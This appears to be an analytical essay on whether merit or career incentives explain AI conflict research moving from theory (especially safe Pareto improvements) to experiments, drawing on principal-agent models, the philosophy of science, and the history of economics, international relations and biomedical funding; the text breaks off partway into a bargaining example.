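CLR has too few people for its SPI agenda, and the most immediate reason to expect theorists to be scarce is a shortage of mentors. A new theorist needs someone who knows which ideas have already failed, and only a handful of people have published on SPIs. DiGiovanni leads CLR's SPI agenda, so teaching would take time away from his own research, even though it is meant to speed that research up.

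Theorists also take longer to train. Someone who can program may be able to run a useful fine-tuning experiment after a few months. Proving something new about bargaining usually requires years of mathematics or economics first, and a researcher may not find out until late whether she is good at original work.

Employers find it harder to judge theorists than experimenters. They can give an experimenter a dataset and look at what she produces in a weekend. They can test a theorist's technique with a set problem in game theory, but the harder part of her job is choosing assumptions that will still make sense for AI systems nobody has built. Two experts may read the same writing sample and disagree about whether the candidate can do this well. A cautious employer may therefore hire an experimenter instead, or hire nobody.

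One could reply that AI conflict research has plenty of potential theorists but too few jobs for them, because universities have already done most of this training. Departments of economics, mathematics and computer science produce graduates every year who can prove theorems about strategic behaviour, and machine learning has many theorists of its own, including the learning theorists at ICLR. Some of these people are willing to work on AI safety when a funder asks, as Bergemann and Morris did for the UK AI Security Institute.

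The record of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) partly supports the reply, since its 2026 fundraising request left out SPI posts. Its 2025 fellowship received a record number of applications, but CLR deliberately took only four people to keep the quality of mentoring and its hiring standard high. This suggests a shortage of mentors, or of applicants good enough for CLR, more than a lack of interest. However, the applications covered all of CLR's subjects, so they do not show how many people wanted to do theory.

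The reply is weaker on whether an economist's training fits the problem. A 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that some common ways of thinking about bargaining hinder research on SPIs, above all the assumption that agents play an equilibrium. It recommends starting from limits on what agents could reasonably believe about each other. Economists use equilibrium constantly, so some would have to drop a long-held habit. But most have also come across rationalizability, a way to work out what players might do if each is rational and expects the others to be rational, without assuming that they predict each other correctly. A good game theorist would probably need only weeks to adjust.

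Persuading a young economist to switch to multi-agent AI safety may be harder than retraining her. She needs publications that her own department will recognise, and a paper on bargaining between future AI systems may not count for much there. So even if departments train people with the right skills, few may be free to use them on this subject. Secure posts would help with this more than another course would.

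### The SPI Fundamentals Program

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tried to reach people with backgrounds in game theory, mathematics, economics, decision theory, formal philosophy, computer science or theoretical physics through the SPI Fundamentals Program, a four-week online course in August 2026. It did not require knowledge of CLR's research. Participants spent five to seven hours a week on readings, exercises and discussion, and could attend office hours with DiGiovanni. In the last week they split into a conceptual stream and an experimental one. CLR offered to pay participants for an optional project the following week.

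The course design makes most sense if the reply about universities is right. Twenty to twenty-eight hours is far too little to turn a beginner into a theorist, but it might be enough to show a trained theorist what an SPI is and which questions are open. CLR told applicants that the course would also test their fit for its planned SPI posts. It tests skill better than an interview does, because DiGiovanni could watch how someone handled unfamiliar problems for a month and could judge their original work on the paid project.

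The course does less to relieve the shortage of mentors, because it depends on the person who already leads the research, and graduates who stay will need supervision too. CLR avoids this problem with another scheme. In June 2026 it began taking on research affiliates, who work independently on subjects such as new agendas and risky ideas that need time to develop. This arrangement suits theory well, but only for people who no longer need a teacher.

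CLR may also try to make its existing theorists more productive. It is building a benchmark of how well language models understand and reason about SPIs, as a step towards automating some of the research. If the models do well, one theorist could test many more arguments in a week. But someone would still have to check the models' reasoning, at least at first, and CLR is short of people who can do that.

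## How can we tell whether merit or incentives caused the shift?

An experimenter can finish papers faster than a theorist, find a mentor more easily and choose between more employers. These advantages could draw people away from theory even if theory mattered more. But researchers who cared only about preventing conflict between AI systems might also choose experiments, since there is now so much to learn about how language models bargain. Both explanations predict that researchers will spend most of their time on experiments, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

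### When an employer can measure only part of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when some are much easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, so a fixed salary would be better. Both could be right about how teachers respond, because a bonus can both increase effort and redirect it.

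In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and alone bears the burden of that effort. The employer sees only a noisy measure of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. A high rate on a noisy measure is expensive because the worker dislikes risk, so the employer has to compensate them for possible bad luck. With two tasks, the best rate also depends on whether they compete for the worker's attention. If work on test skills leaves a teacher with less energy for other work that the school can't measure, the school should pay less for test scores than it otherwise would. It should pay more if teaching one kind of skill makes it easier to teach the other.

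Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. An hour spent on finishing on time is as tiring as an hour spent on care. The best contract is then a flat fee, even if the contractor does not mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to take no care. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks, which is probably truer of researchers than of builders.

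If funders are like an employer, with experiments as the measured task and theory as the unmeasured one, Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice is to reward experimental results less strongly. Funders cannot simply reward good theory more, because they have trouble recognising it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. In research on AI conflict, that would mean judging experimenters by their results and giving theorists secure, long-term salaries. Ordinary grants already provide some of that security, because they pay before anyone knows the result, though a grant that depends on yearly milestones works more like a bonus. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) argues that grants are probably a better way to support early, exploratory science than patents, prizes or procurement contracts.

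The model fits research imperfectly. It has one employer, who knows what the unmeasured task is worth, whereas researchers answer to many evaluators who disagree about the value of theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to analyzing pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but a good theorist's reputation may come to reflect the quality of her work over a career. It is also unclear how much theory and experiments compete. A theorist who reads transcripts of AI models bargaining may get ideas for theorems, and in that case rewarding experiments would help theory too.

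### The same split for opposite reasons

A small example with invented numbers shows why we can infer so little from how a researcher divides her time. She has 10 units of time and spends e on experiments and t on theory. The field gains √e + b√t, where b is the value of theory relative to experiments. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of time on either activity adds less than the one before.

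Evaluators see all the value of her experiments but only a share s of the value of her theory. If she wants to impress them, she maximises √e + s·b√t. She does best when a little more time would earn the same credit in either activity, so e/t = 1/(s·b)².

| Value of theory (b) | Share that evaluators see (s) | Time she chooses, e and t | Field's gain | Best division, e and t | Gain from best division |
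|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 and 2 | 3.54 | 8 and 2 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 and 2 | 5.66 | 2 and 8 | 7.07 |

She spends four-fifths of her time on experiments in every case, because s·b is always 0.5. When b is 0.5, merit fully explains her choice. When b is 2, she should be doing mostly theory, and the field loses a fifth of what it could have gained because evaluators undervalue theory. When b is 1, both explanations are partly true. She should spend half her time on experiments, but the loss from spending more is only about 5%.

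Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice could help or harm the field, depending on which case is real. If funders cut the credit for experiments to a quarter of their value and change nothing else, the researcher switches to 2 units of experiments and 8 of theory in all three cases. If b, the value of theory relative to experiments, is 2, the field's gain rises from 5.66 to 7.07. If b is 0.5, the gain falls from 3.54 to 2.83. A funder who cuts this credit without knowing what theory is worth could do about as much harm as good.

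### Dividing researchers between approaches

A field may do best if its researchers don't all choose the same method. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can either use X-ray images or guess at the structure by building models out of toy parts, and each chemist has a better chance with X-rays. If they all choose X-rays for that reason, the community fails whenever model-building would have worked and X-rays do not.

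Kitcher then supposed that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Crowding makes a method less attractive, so some chemists try the other one.

For example, suppose 20 chemists are choosing between X-rays and toy models. With unlimited staff, X-rays would have a 50% chance of success and toy models 30%, and each person added to a method closes about 39% of the remaining gap between its current chance and that maximum. The numbers are invented, but the formula is one of Kitcher's, as is the simplifying assumption that the two methods never both succeed. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance of success is 50%. If the chemists are seeking a prize, 13 settle on X-rays and 7 on toy models, which raises the chance to 79%, and no other division would add even one percentage point.

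Self-interest can therefore produce a better division of labour than a pure desire for truth. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a related case for giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Making the same discovery again usually adds little, and researchers who weigh a programme's chances against the credit they can expect will favour promising programmes without all joining the same one. On this view, people who took up experiments to advance their careers may have helped AI conflict research, since most of the field's early work was theoretical.

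That defence works only if credit is available for both approaches. Kitcher assumed that anyone can recognise a correct answer, whichever method produced it. If evaluators give a success with toy models only a quarter of the credit, all but one of the 20 chemists end up on X-rays and the chance of success falls to 62%. That still beats the truth-seekers' 50%, so badly skewed credit can be better than none. AI conflict research also differs from the chemists' problem because theorists and experimenters often seek different answers. For example, measuring whether today's models keep to their original demands does not replace a theorem about when a rational agent would.

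Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people use them. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and the toy models need 30 of them to reach their full 30% chance of success. A chemist who switches from X-rays to the models by herself has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% if she stays. If ten switch together, each has about a 0.8% chance. His remedy was laboratories whose directors can move a whole group at once.

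A theorist who works on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) may, like the lone chemist, have hardly anyone to check her proofs or build on them. She could be right to avoid the topic even if it would be worth paying ten theorists to work on it together. Institutions' decisions may therefore matter more than individual ambition. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, similarly argues that institutions inside and outside science, as well as an invisible hand, shape the division of labor among researchers.

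The search for credit can distort experimental work too. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Strevens's defence assumes the first discovery settles the question, which it does not if nobody can replicate it. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with only 11%, yet the studies they could not replicate had been cited about as often as the others. Even sound experiments on language models need repeating, because the models change. If incentives distort research on AI conflict, they probably affect which experiments people run as well as how many.

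Other work does not settle whether credit helps overall. Strevens himself, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examined ways the priority rule might fall short. Zollman's *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016) uses an economic model of scientists' choices and reaches mixed conclusions.

### Stated reasons and timing

In the example of the researcher with 10 units of time, b depends on the questions and the tools available, while s depends on who is judging. An event that changes only b or only s could show whether merit or incentives caused the shift.

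Asking researchers for their reasons is easier but less informative. Most people would rather say they chose the most important work than the most rewarding, so admissions of self-interest deserve more weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk came close to such an admission when it listed building a reputation as a goal, but that is also a merit-based reason if the reputation helps persuade AI companies to adopt its findings.

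Sincere answers can mislead as well. If funders mainly support people who already believe in experiments, their grantees can truthfully say they chose experiments on the merits. The funders' preferences would still determine what the field does, without changing anyone's mind. Interviews with successful applicants would not reveal this, but interviews with people who left or never got a grant might.

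Timing is more useful evidence. Experiments should have followed the release of capable models if better tools caused the shift, or the funding calls if those caused it. Akata and colleagues' first results on GPT-4 came within about three months of its release, but the calls that most clearly favour work on deployed agents came in 2025 and 2026. In this case at least, researchers seem to have started before the calls.

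This weakly supports the merit explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation was already funding research on negotiation between language models in 2023, so some money arrived at about the same time as the tools. The same releases also created jobs and a large audience for anyone who studied language models. Because a release raises both the scientific value and the career value of experiments, we can't tell from the timing which one caused the shift.

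Comparing subjects that became possible at the same time is more revealing. When CLR chose personas over interactions between models in 2025, both subjects were feasible and about equally legible. Neither new tools nor legibility in general explains the choice, so CLR's own reasons deserve more weight. CLR's work on interaction fell in 2023, but CLR was short of money that year, so the fall may not reflect any change in the merits of theory.

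### Secure researchers and new money

If evaluators are pushing people into experiments, researchers who no longer need to please them should do more theory. In the example, a secure researcher acts as if s were 1. She keeps her 8 units of experiments if b is 0.5, but cuts them to 2 if b is 2. We could test this by observing tenured professors, holders of long grants with few conditions, and perhaps CLR's research affiliates.

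The evidence is thin and mixed. Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon had a four-year grant, and people connected with the laboratory continued to prove theorems about SPIs. But the Cooperative AI Foundation had chosen to back a theorist, so we would expect the theoretical work to continue. Oesterheld, who had helped found the theory of SPIs, also chose to test surrogate goals on language models. We would expect this if experiments had become worth a theorist's time, although even an established researcher may care what funders think.

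A fair comparison would follow the same researchers before and after their jobs or funding became secure. Better still, a funder could choose 20 of 40 qualified researchers by lottery, give them long grants with no milestones, and compare what the two groups worked on. This could still mislead if it ended too soon, because someone who has spent six years learning to train models may keep doing so after winning a grant rather than take years to learn to prove theorems. If nobody switched in the first two years, that would not show that experiments deserved all of their time.

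If new funding for theory attracts applicants, that doesn't by itself show that theorists were waiting for support, because a funder who pays enough can attract people to a worthless subject too. The large number of applications to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is little evidence of interest in theory, because the programme also funds experiments. But the institute was able to recruit economists such as Bergemann and Morris, which rules out one simple version of the merit explanation, in which theory declined because no one capable wanted to do it.

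The results of a funding programme for theory matter more than the number of applicants. If theory is worth little, the extra theorists will mostly write papers that only other theorists need. If it is valuable and evaluators have overlooked it, some of the new results should change which experiments people run or how companies design their agents. It will take years to find out, and a funder may close the programme before then.

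CLR's return to SPIs in 2026 is weak evidence against a purely financial explanation, because CLR had not asked donors to fund any SPI posts a few months earlier. Some workshop participants also wanted more conceptual work, which suggests that theory had an audience.

### Work that nobody understands

Evaluators who seem to overlook most of the value of theory may be right about how much it will achieve, although the discussion so far has treated them as a source of error. One reason, implied by CLR's case for legible work, is that a company can't adopt a proposal it does not understand.

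In the example, suppose that s is the share of theory's value that a company can understand and use, and that the rest has no effect. The field then gains only √e + s·b√t, which is what the ambitious researcher was maximising. With b at 2 and s at 0.25, her 8 units of experiments and 2 of theory are therefore also the best choice for the field. There is no need to correct her incentives, and the only thing to improve is the company's understanding of theory.

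In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai accepts part of this argument but draws a different conclusion. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI system until it was solved. Dai agrees that solutions to obscure problems are unlikely to make it into deployed systems. But work on legible problems may be worth little or even do harm, because solving them removes a reason to delay deployment and so leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai therefore thinks that the most important work is to make obscure problems legible, and that doing so is almost as good as solving them.

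Conflict between AI systems is a possible case. A company might test its agent, find that it never makes threats, and let it negotiate with other companies' agents. If nobody at the company understood the problem of incompatible commitments, the reassuring test result could hasten the situation theorists worry about.

Dai's argument assumes that leaders would wait for someone to solve the problems they understand. If competition would make them deploy the agent anyway, the test would not bring the danger closer, and it might make the agent safer. Dai also describes a counterargument from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In these terms, it is that solving some obscure problems requires solving more legible ones first. For example, researchers may have to learn how to change a model's traits reliably before they can train it to follow an SPI. That would make persona research useful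 for bargaining even when no experiment includes a second agent. But it is a reason to study the traits that an SPI requires, not any trait that attracts attention.

Legibility can also change with time and effort. One commenter on Dai's post thinks the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris was asking, in a 2023 talk, which problems laboratories overlook now but will recognise by the time they are close to deploying transformative AI. A theory of SPIs might therefore be worth developing even if companies do not understand it today.

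A more accessible explanation can help work gain recognition. Rubin and Schneider (2021) note in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that James Sakoda published computational models of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, and that Schelling's model is a special case of one of Sakoda's. Researchers still call it the Schelling model, apparently in part because Schelling later wrote a more accessible book. Both men were modellers, so the difference in recognition did not come from one doing theory and the other experiments.

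In the example, suppose the researcher could make a company understand all of her theory by spending one unit of time explaining it. She would have 9 units left, and their best use would give the field 6.71 instead of 3.54. One unit is optimistic for some proofs, but explanation would still be worthwhile if it took several. A field that values legibility for its effects should therefore pay people to explain theory, as well as paying for work that is already easy to understand.

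Legibility is a merit only if the people who understand the work can use it. A conference acceptance may get a researcher a job even if nobody at an AI company reads her paper. A benchmark can meet a grant milestone and never affect how anyone trains a model. In these cases legibility helps the researcher or her employer but does not make conflict between AI systems less likely.

Uptake by companies is better evidence, but it has its own bias. A commenter on Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, expects alignment work at AI laboratories to be on legible problems almost by definition. If so, laboratories will tend to take up research on problems they already recognise, and may pass over a theory more because it is unfamiliar than because it lacks value.

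CLR's reputation is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the companies that followed up its work on malicious traits will also listen to it about SPIs. One could check by comparing how companies respond to SPI proposals from CLR with how they respond to similar proposals from people whose experiments they have never read. If the responses were the same, CLR's reputation would have done little for research on conflict, even if it had helped CLR raise money and hire.

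## What happened when other fields moved from theory to data?

Economics and international relations both shifted from theory towards data before anyone could experiment on language models. Better data and methods seem to explain much of the shift in economics, and the discipline was large enough for theorists to keep publishing in their own journals. Two prominent scholars of international relations blame career incentives for the shift in their field, but they support this with more argument than measurement. Neither discipline tested what happens when incentives change. The closest thing to such a test comes from the life sciences, where economists compared scientists on strict and lenient grants.

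### The decline of pure theory in economics

In *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, Hamermesh (2012) skimmed 748 articles to identify their methods. These were all the full-length articles that three leading American journals published in one year of each decade.

| Year | Articles | Pure theory | Theory with simulation | Existing data | Authors' own data | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
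| 1963 | 86 | 50.7% | 1.5% | 39.1% | 8.7% | 0% |
| 1973 | 119 | 54.6% | 4.2% | 37.0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 1983 | 125 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 35.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1993 | 136 | 32.4% | 7.3% | 47.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 2003 | 135 | 28.9% | 11.1% | 38.5% | 17.8% | 3.7% |
| 2011 | 147 | 19.1% | 8.8% | 29.9% | 34.0% | 8.2% |

(The percentages for 1963 leave out 17 articles that he could not classify.)

The number of theoretical articles fell along with their share, from 72 in 1983 to 28 in 2011. In machine learning, by contrast, theorists did not publish less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that theory's share of papers at five leading AI conferences fell from 10% in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but only because empirical work grew so fast. A falling share can therefore mean that theorists are leaving or that others are arriving, and the two would need different remedies.

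Hamermesh's sample is small, and one unusual year could distort a whole decade. In *Economic Research Evolves*, Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017) used software trained on hand-classified papers to sort 134,892 articles from 80 journals. Empirical work made up about half of all articles from 1980 to 1995 and a little over 60% by 2015. When they gave more weight to influential journals, the empirical share rose from about a third in the early 1980s to more than 55%. Much of the change was therefore in where empirical papers appeared. It also happened within subjects such as labour economics and public finance, rather than through economists moving from theoretical subjects to practical ones.

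Meanwhile, theorists gained journals of their own. *Games and Economic Behavior* began in 1989 and *Economic Theory* in 1991, and together they published 218 papers in 2014. The older *Journal of Economic Theory* went from 64 papers in 1980 to 130 in 2014. Specialist journals were publishing far more theory than before, although someone who read only the three leading journals would have thought theory was disappearing.

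AI conflict research could not absorb a shift from theory to data the way other fields did. It has only a few dozen specialists, too few to fill a journal, and if the two or three people working on a theoretical question stop, there may be nobody left to continue it elsewhere. Some theoretical work can move to universities, where theorists prove results about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), but these theorists depend on a handful of supervisors and laboratories.

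### Better methods or better careers?

Hamermesh suggests several causes, which he calls speculation. The internet made it much easier for economists to assemble their own data, cheaper computing let them simulate complicated models, and they built laboratories in which people play games for money. These are all merit explanations, because each change made empirical work more informative or easier to do. His remaining suggestion is that theory became so difficult that editors published less of it once they realised few of their readers could follow it. That is closer to a problem of legibility, although an editor might reasonably think that an article nobody understands is of little use.

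Better research designs probably also mattered. If one region raises its minimum wage and a similar neighbour does not, an economist can compare the changes in employment in the two regions, which removes any trend they share. This method is called difference-in-differences. *Theory and Measurement* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 2016) describes how Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke credited designs of this kind with a "credibility revolution" in empirical economics. Experimenters on language models have a further advantage, since they can change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

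If economists had followed their career interests, one might expect empirical work to have brought more citations or higher salaries when they took it up. The evidence is mixed. Angrist and colleagues found that economists cited theoretical papers from the 1980s and 1990s far more often than empirical ones, and that empirical papers caught up only around 2000. Yet the empirical share of influential publications had been rising since about 1985. Part of theory's lead came from the fields and journals where it was published. Among papers in the same field and journal, the gap had closed by the late 1980s, so economists who switched early may not have given up many citations. Biddle and Hamermesh also report that employers still pay theorists a premium. This could reflect a shortage of people who can do the mathematics, but it fits poorly with the view that economists left theory for higher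 pay.

Economics journals did come to demand data. *Is there really an empirical turn in economics?*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes the economist Dani Rodrik saying that in some fields it is "virtually impossible" to publish in top journals without serious empirical analysis. Rodrik thinks this has been good for economics. If editors adopted the standard because it improved research, a young economist who followed it to get a job was responding to both merit and an incentive, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

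Editors' choices cannot fully explain the shift from theory to data, however. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) covers working papers from two research networks, the NBER and CEPR, which economists circulate before journals accept them. The share of theoretical and other non-empirical work among these papers fell from 51% in 1980 to 28% in 2023. Economists may have been anticipating what editors would accept, but the decline was already present before editors selected papers for publication.

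The differences between subjects also support the merit explanation. In the same collection, about half of the papers on macroeconomics and on industrial organisation (the study of how firms compete) were non-empirical. In Angrist and colleagues' weighted figures, over 90% of recent work on labour and development was empirical. Labour economists can compare thousands of workers or firms, but macroeconomists have few national economies to compare and usually cannot find two that differ in only one policy. If fashion alone had driven the shift to empirical work, the shift should have depended less on what researchers could learn from each subject's data.

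Hamermesh also has some evidence on whether individual economists switched from theory to empirical work. Of the 82 economists who appeared in his sample in at least two decades, 55 had published a theoretical article. Sixty percent of those 55 published only theory, 31% went from theory to empirical work, and 9% went the other way. Since most of these theorists didn't switch, newcomers probably account for much of the field's change. The sample misses anyone who stopped publishing in the three journals, so some theorists may have been forced out. For AI conflict research, this pattern suggests that the choices of this year's fellows may matter more than those of established researchers.

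Economists turned to data after several decades of building formal theory. Biddle and Hamermesh describe a consensus from the 1960s to the early 1990s under which an empirical paper in applied microeconomics (the study of how people and firms behave) normally began with a mathematical model. Researchers who worked this way usually knew which theoretical quantity they were measuring. The consensus has since eroded. The economist Michael Keane has objected to the idea that empirical work can come before theory, and Angus Deaton has lamented that American graduate schools stopped teaching price theory. AI conflict research has had much less time to build its own theory, although it can borrow from game theory.

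Economic theory also has a different audience. In separate work on how other disciplines cite economics, Angrist and colleagues found that computer science and operations research draw mostly on economic theory. Computer scientists have to design systems before they can observe any behaviour, which may be why theorems about auctions or incentives are useful to them. An AI company is in a similar position when it decides how its agents should make commitments.

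### When economists had too much theory

By the early 1980s, some economists thought their discipline had far too much theory. Hamermesh notes that Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate known for measuring how much each industry buys from the others, complained in 1982 that the field had become sterile. By then, most articles in leading journals were either pure theory or analyses of data that someone else had collected. In Hamermesh's sample for 1983, only three of 125 articles used data that their authors had put together.

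If Leontief was right, much of the later fall in theory corrected an excess, and 1983 is the wrong baseline for a healthy level of theory. The correction was also incomplete. Angrist and colleagues mention that macroeconomists again faced criticism for ivory-tower theorising after the 2008 financial crisis, although macroeconomics too had become more empirical by then.

This is a warning for anyone who takes Clifton's 2020 agenda as the natural state of AI conflict research. A field that begins with almost only theory will probably need to shift towards experiments eventually. But Leontief complained that economists had neglected facts they could have gathered, and Clifton had no such facts to gather in 2020. The comparison fits today's theorists better, because they can test a model's behaviour in an afternoon and have less excuse for guessing at it.

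### The argument in international relations

AI conflict research borrows more from international relations than from any other social science except economics. Clifton, for example, adapted James Fearon's article on the causes of war for AI systems. In *Leaving Theory Behind*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2013) count Fearon's article among the classics of international relations. They argue that American scholars are giving up such theoretical work for what they call simplistic hypothesis testing, which means collecting data and checking whether two things are correlated without much thought about why they should be.

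Mearsheimer and Walt give the example of a series of studies on fighting insurgents. In the first, Jason Lyall found that indiscriminate Russian violence reduced attacks in Chechnya. In the second, he found that sweeps by Chechen forces worked better than Russian ones, mainly because the Chechens were more discriminating. In the third, he and Isaiah Wilson found that highly mechanised armies are more likely to lose such wars. This seems to conflict with the first study, since the Russian army was highly mechanised and the violence consisted mostly of artillery fire. Mearsheimer and Walt accept that each result may be sound and that someone could reconcile them, but they argue that this takes a theory and that few scholars are working on one.

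They blame incentives for most of this. A department can teach statistics to almost any capable student, but nobody knows how to teach the imagination that a good theorist needs. Universities also want students to finish their doctorates quickly, and a student who tries to develop a new theory may never succeed. Students on the job market need many publications, and with a suitable dataset they can produce several by varying the question slightly. Each new result that conflicts with an old one creates work for more hypothesis testers.

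Mearsheimer and Walt also consider less cynical explanations for the shift. Theorists may have run out of important new things to say, at least for a while. Data and software have made testing easier, and an influential textbook taught a generation of students to think about research in statistical terms. Mearsheimer and Walt grant that the first explanation has some merit and that easier testing may partly explain the shift. They deny that either justifies it, because so much of the data is poor and the findings do not accumulate into general knowledge.

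The paper contains little evidence that could separate these causes. Mearsheimer and Walt draw on surveys in which fewer than half of international relations scholars said they mainly used quantitative methods, though more articles in leading journals used them than any other approach. This could mean that editors favour statistics or that people who use them write faster. Respondents named three theorists as the most influential scholars of the previous 20 years, so theory still brought prestige to those who succeeded at it. The surveys also found that the share of articles with no theory fell from 47% in 1980 to 7% in 2006. Mearsheimer and Walt reply that authors now mention theory without making much use of it. That may be true, but they did not measure it across the literature, and both are theorists with a stake in the answer.

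Other scholars disputed the diagnosis. Some replied that the remedy for poor data is better data, and that a finding without a theory can still prompt theorists to look for an explanation. Their example was the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely if ever fight one another. Mearsheimer and Walt drew the opposite lesson from it, because decades of testing had confirmed the pattern without producing a convincing explanation. Critics also pointed out that some of Mearsheimer's own predictions had failed, including one about the rise of Germany after the Cold War. Mearsheimer and Walt concede that no existing theory of international relations has much predictive power. Scholars in the field therefore had good reason to look beyond its most admired theories, and international relations is perhaps a better example than economics of theory running ahead of the evidence.

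Nexon and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson took a different view in the same special issue of the *European Journal of International Relations*. They argued that if theory means an account of what world politics is made of and how the parts interact, scholars had more of it than ever and lacked only a good way to organise it. A year later, in a reply in the same journal titled *The closing of the American mind*, Levine was also concerned with reification, the habit of treating an abstract concept as a thing. On that view, a discipline could give theorists more jobs and still end up with poor theory.

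The arguments about training and hiring apply well to AI conflict research, where it is also hard to teach people to theorise and junior researchers also need results they can show to employers. A small field is probably more exposed to these problems, because one unproductive theorist may be a tenth of its theoretical staff. AI conflict research also shares the problem that the most important events have never happened. Mearsheimer and Walt note that nobody can do ordinary statistics on nuclear wars, and the same is true of catastrophic conflicts between AI systems.

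Mearsheimer and Walt's complaints about data apply less well to research on AI conflict. Countries calculate defence spending in different ways, and scholars cannot go back and make them use the same method. However, someone who doubts a result about how language models negotiate can often rerun the negotiation with a different definition of a threat. Mearsheimer and Walt also objected that experiments raise questions of external validity and tend to steer a field towards whatever it can test, even if that matters less. For AI conflict, this objection is stronger than the one about data, because even a perfect replication may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

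The two fields also differ in how well outsiders can understand the research. Mearsheimer and Walt say that statistical techniques are so obscure that colleagues who cannot follow them count publications instead, and that the research becomes less accessible to policymakers. Experiments on AI conflict are usually easier to explain to a company than proofs. If so, the move towards experiments should make AI conflict research more useful to the people it is meant to influence, the reverse of what Mearsheimer and Walt think happened in their own field.

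### Long grants in the life sciences

Neither discipline shows what researchers would have done under other incentives. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, came closer by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed investigators for five-year terms, let them change direction and tolerated early failures. Scientists with ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, had shorter review cycles, had to say in advance what they would deliver, and could lose their funding if a project failed.

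HHMI chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so simply comparing them with other scientists would not show the effect of an appointment. Azoulay and colleagues therefore drew their comparison group from NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate how likely he or she was to receive an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI appointees. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, if both groups had been publishing two highly cited papers a year, and afterwards the HHMI group published four and the comparison group three, the estimated effect would be one extra paper a year. The comparison group's increase is subtracted because it would probably have happened in the HHMI group anyway.

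They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also moved into new topics more often and had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. This is what one would expect from people who take more risks. The extra failures are hard to explain by saying that HHMI picked better scientists, who should have had fewer of them.

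Selection remains a problem. HHMI's reviewers can read a candidate's plans and ask colleagues about unpublished results, while Azoulay and colleagues could match scientists only on what was in the records. If the reviewers were good at spotting scientists about to make a risky breakthrough, some of the estimated effect comes from whom they chose rather than from the terms of the award. An HHMI appointment also brings money and prestige, which attract good students and perhaps citations. We cannot tell from the study how much a longer grant would achieve without them.

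Biologists in both groups did mostly experimental work, so the study does not compare theory with experiment either. It supports a narrower claim, that scientists explore more when a funder does not hold them to early results. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives when much of a job is hard to measure. It also raises concern about AI safety grants that last one or two years and depend on milestones. Theorists might gain most from longer grants because their results arrive unpredictably, but experimenters would gain too. Companies release several generations of models in five years, so a researcher who has promised a benchmark for today's models may have to finish it after it has stopped being interesting. A researcher with an HHMI-style grant could drop it.

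HHMI had advantages that a funder of AI conflict research lacks. It could choose from many biologists with long publication records, in a field where citations are at least some evidence of quality. Few theorists of AI conflict have such a record, and if only a dozen people could cite a paper on SPIs, a citation count would be little help in judging whether a five-year grant had worked. The funder would have to rely more on its own judgement of people, and with so few specialists to choose from, one bad choice could tie up a noticeable part of the field's money for years.

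## What is lost when theoretical questions about AI conflict go unstaffed?

A funder deciding whether to fund a theorist for five years needs to know what work would go undone without her. The loss is probably largest on questions that someone has to answer before AI systems begin making binding commitments, because a late answer could be useless. Several of these questions concern safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Theorists have proved that SPIs exist in some games but do not yet know when a self-interested agent would agree to one, and they could not find out by running more experiments on current models.

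### When would both sides agree to an SPI?

A small example shows why someone might refuse an SPI even though it leaves every party better off than their original strategies would have.

A and B are dividing 100 units. A can demand 50, which B always accepts, or 60, which B accepts with probability 0.75. If B refuses, they fight. If a fight leaves both with 0, demanding 60 gives A 0.75 × 60 = 45 on average, so A demands 50 and B gets the other 50.

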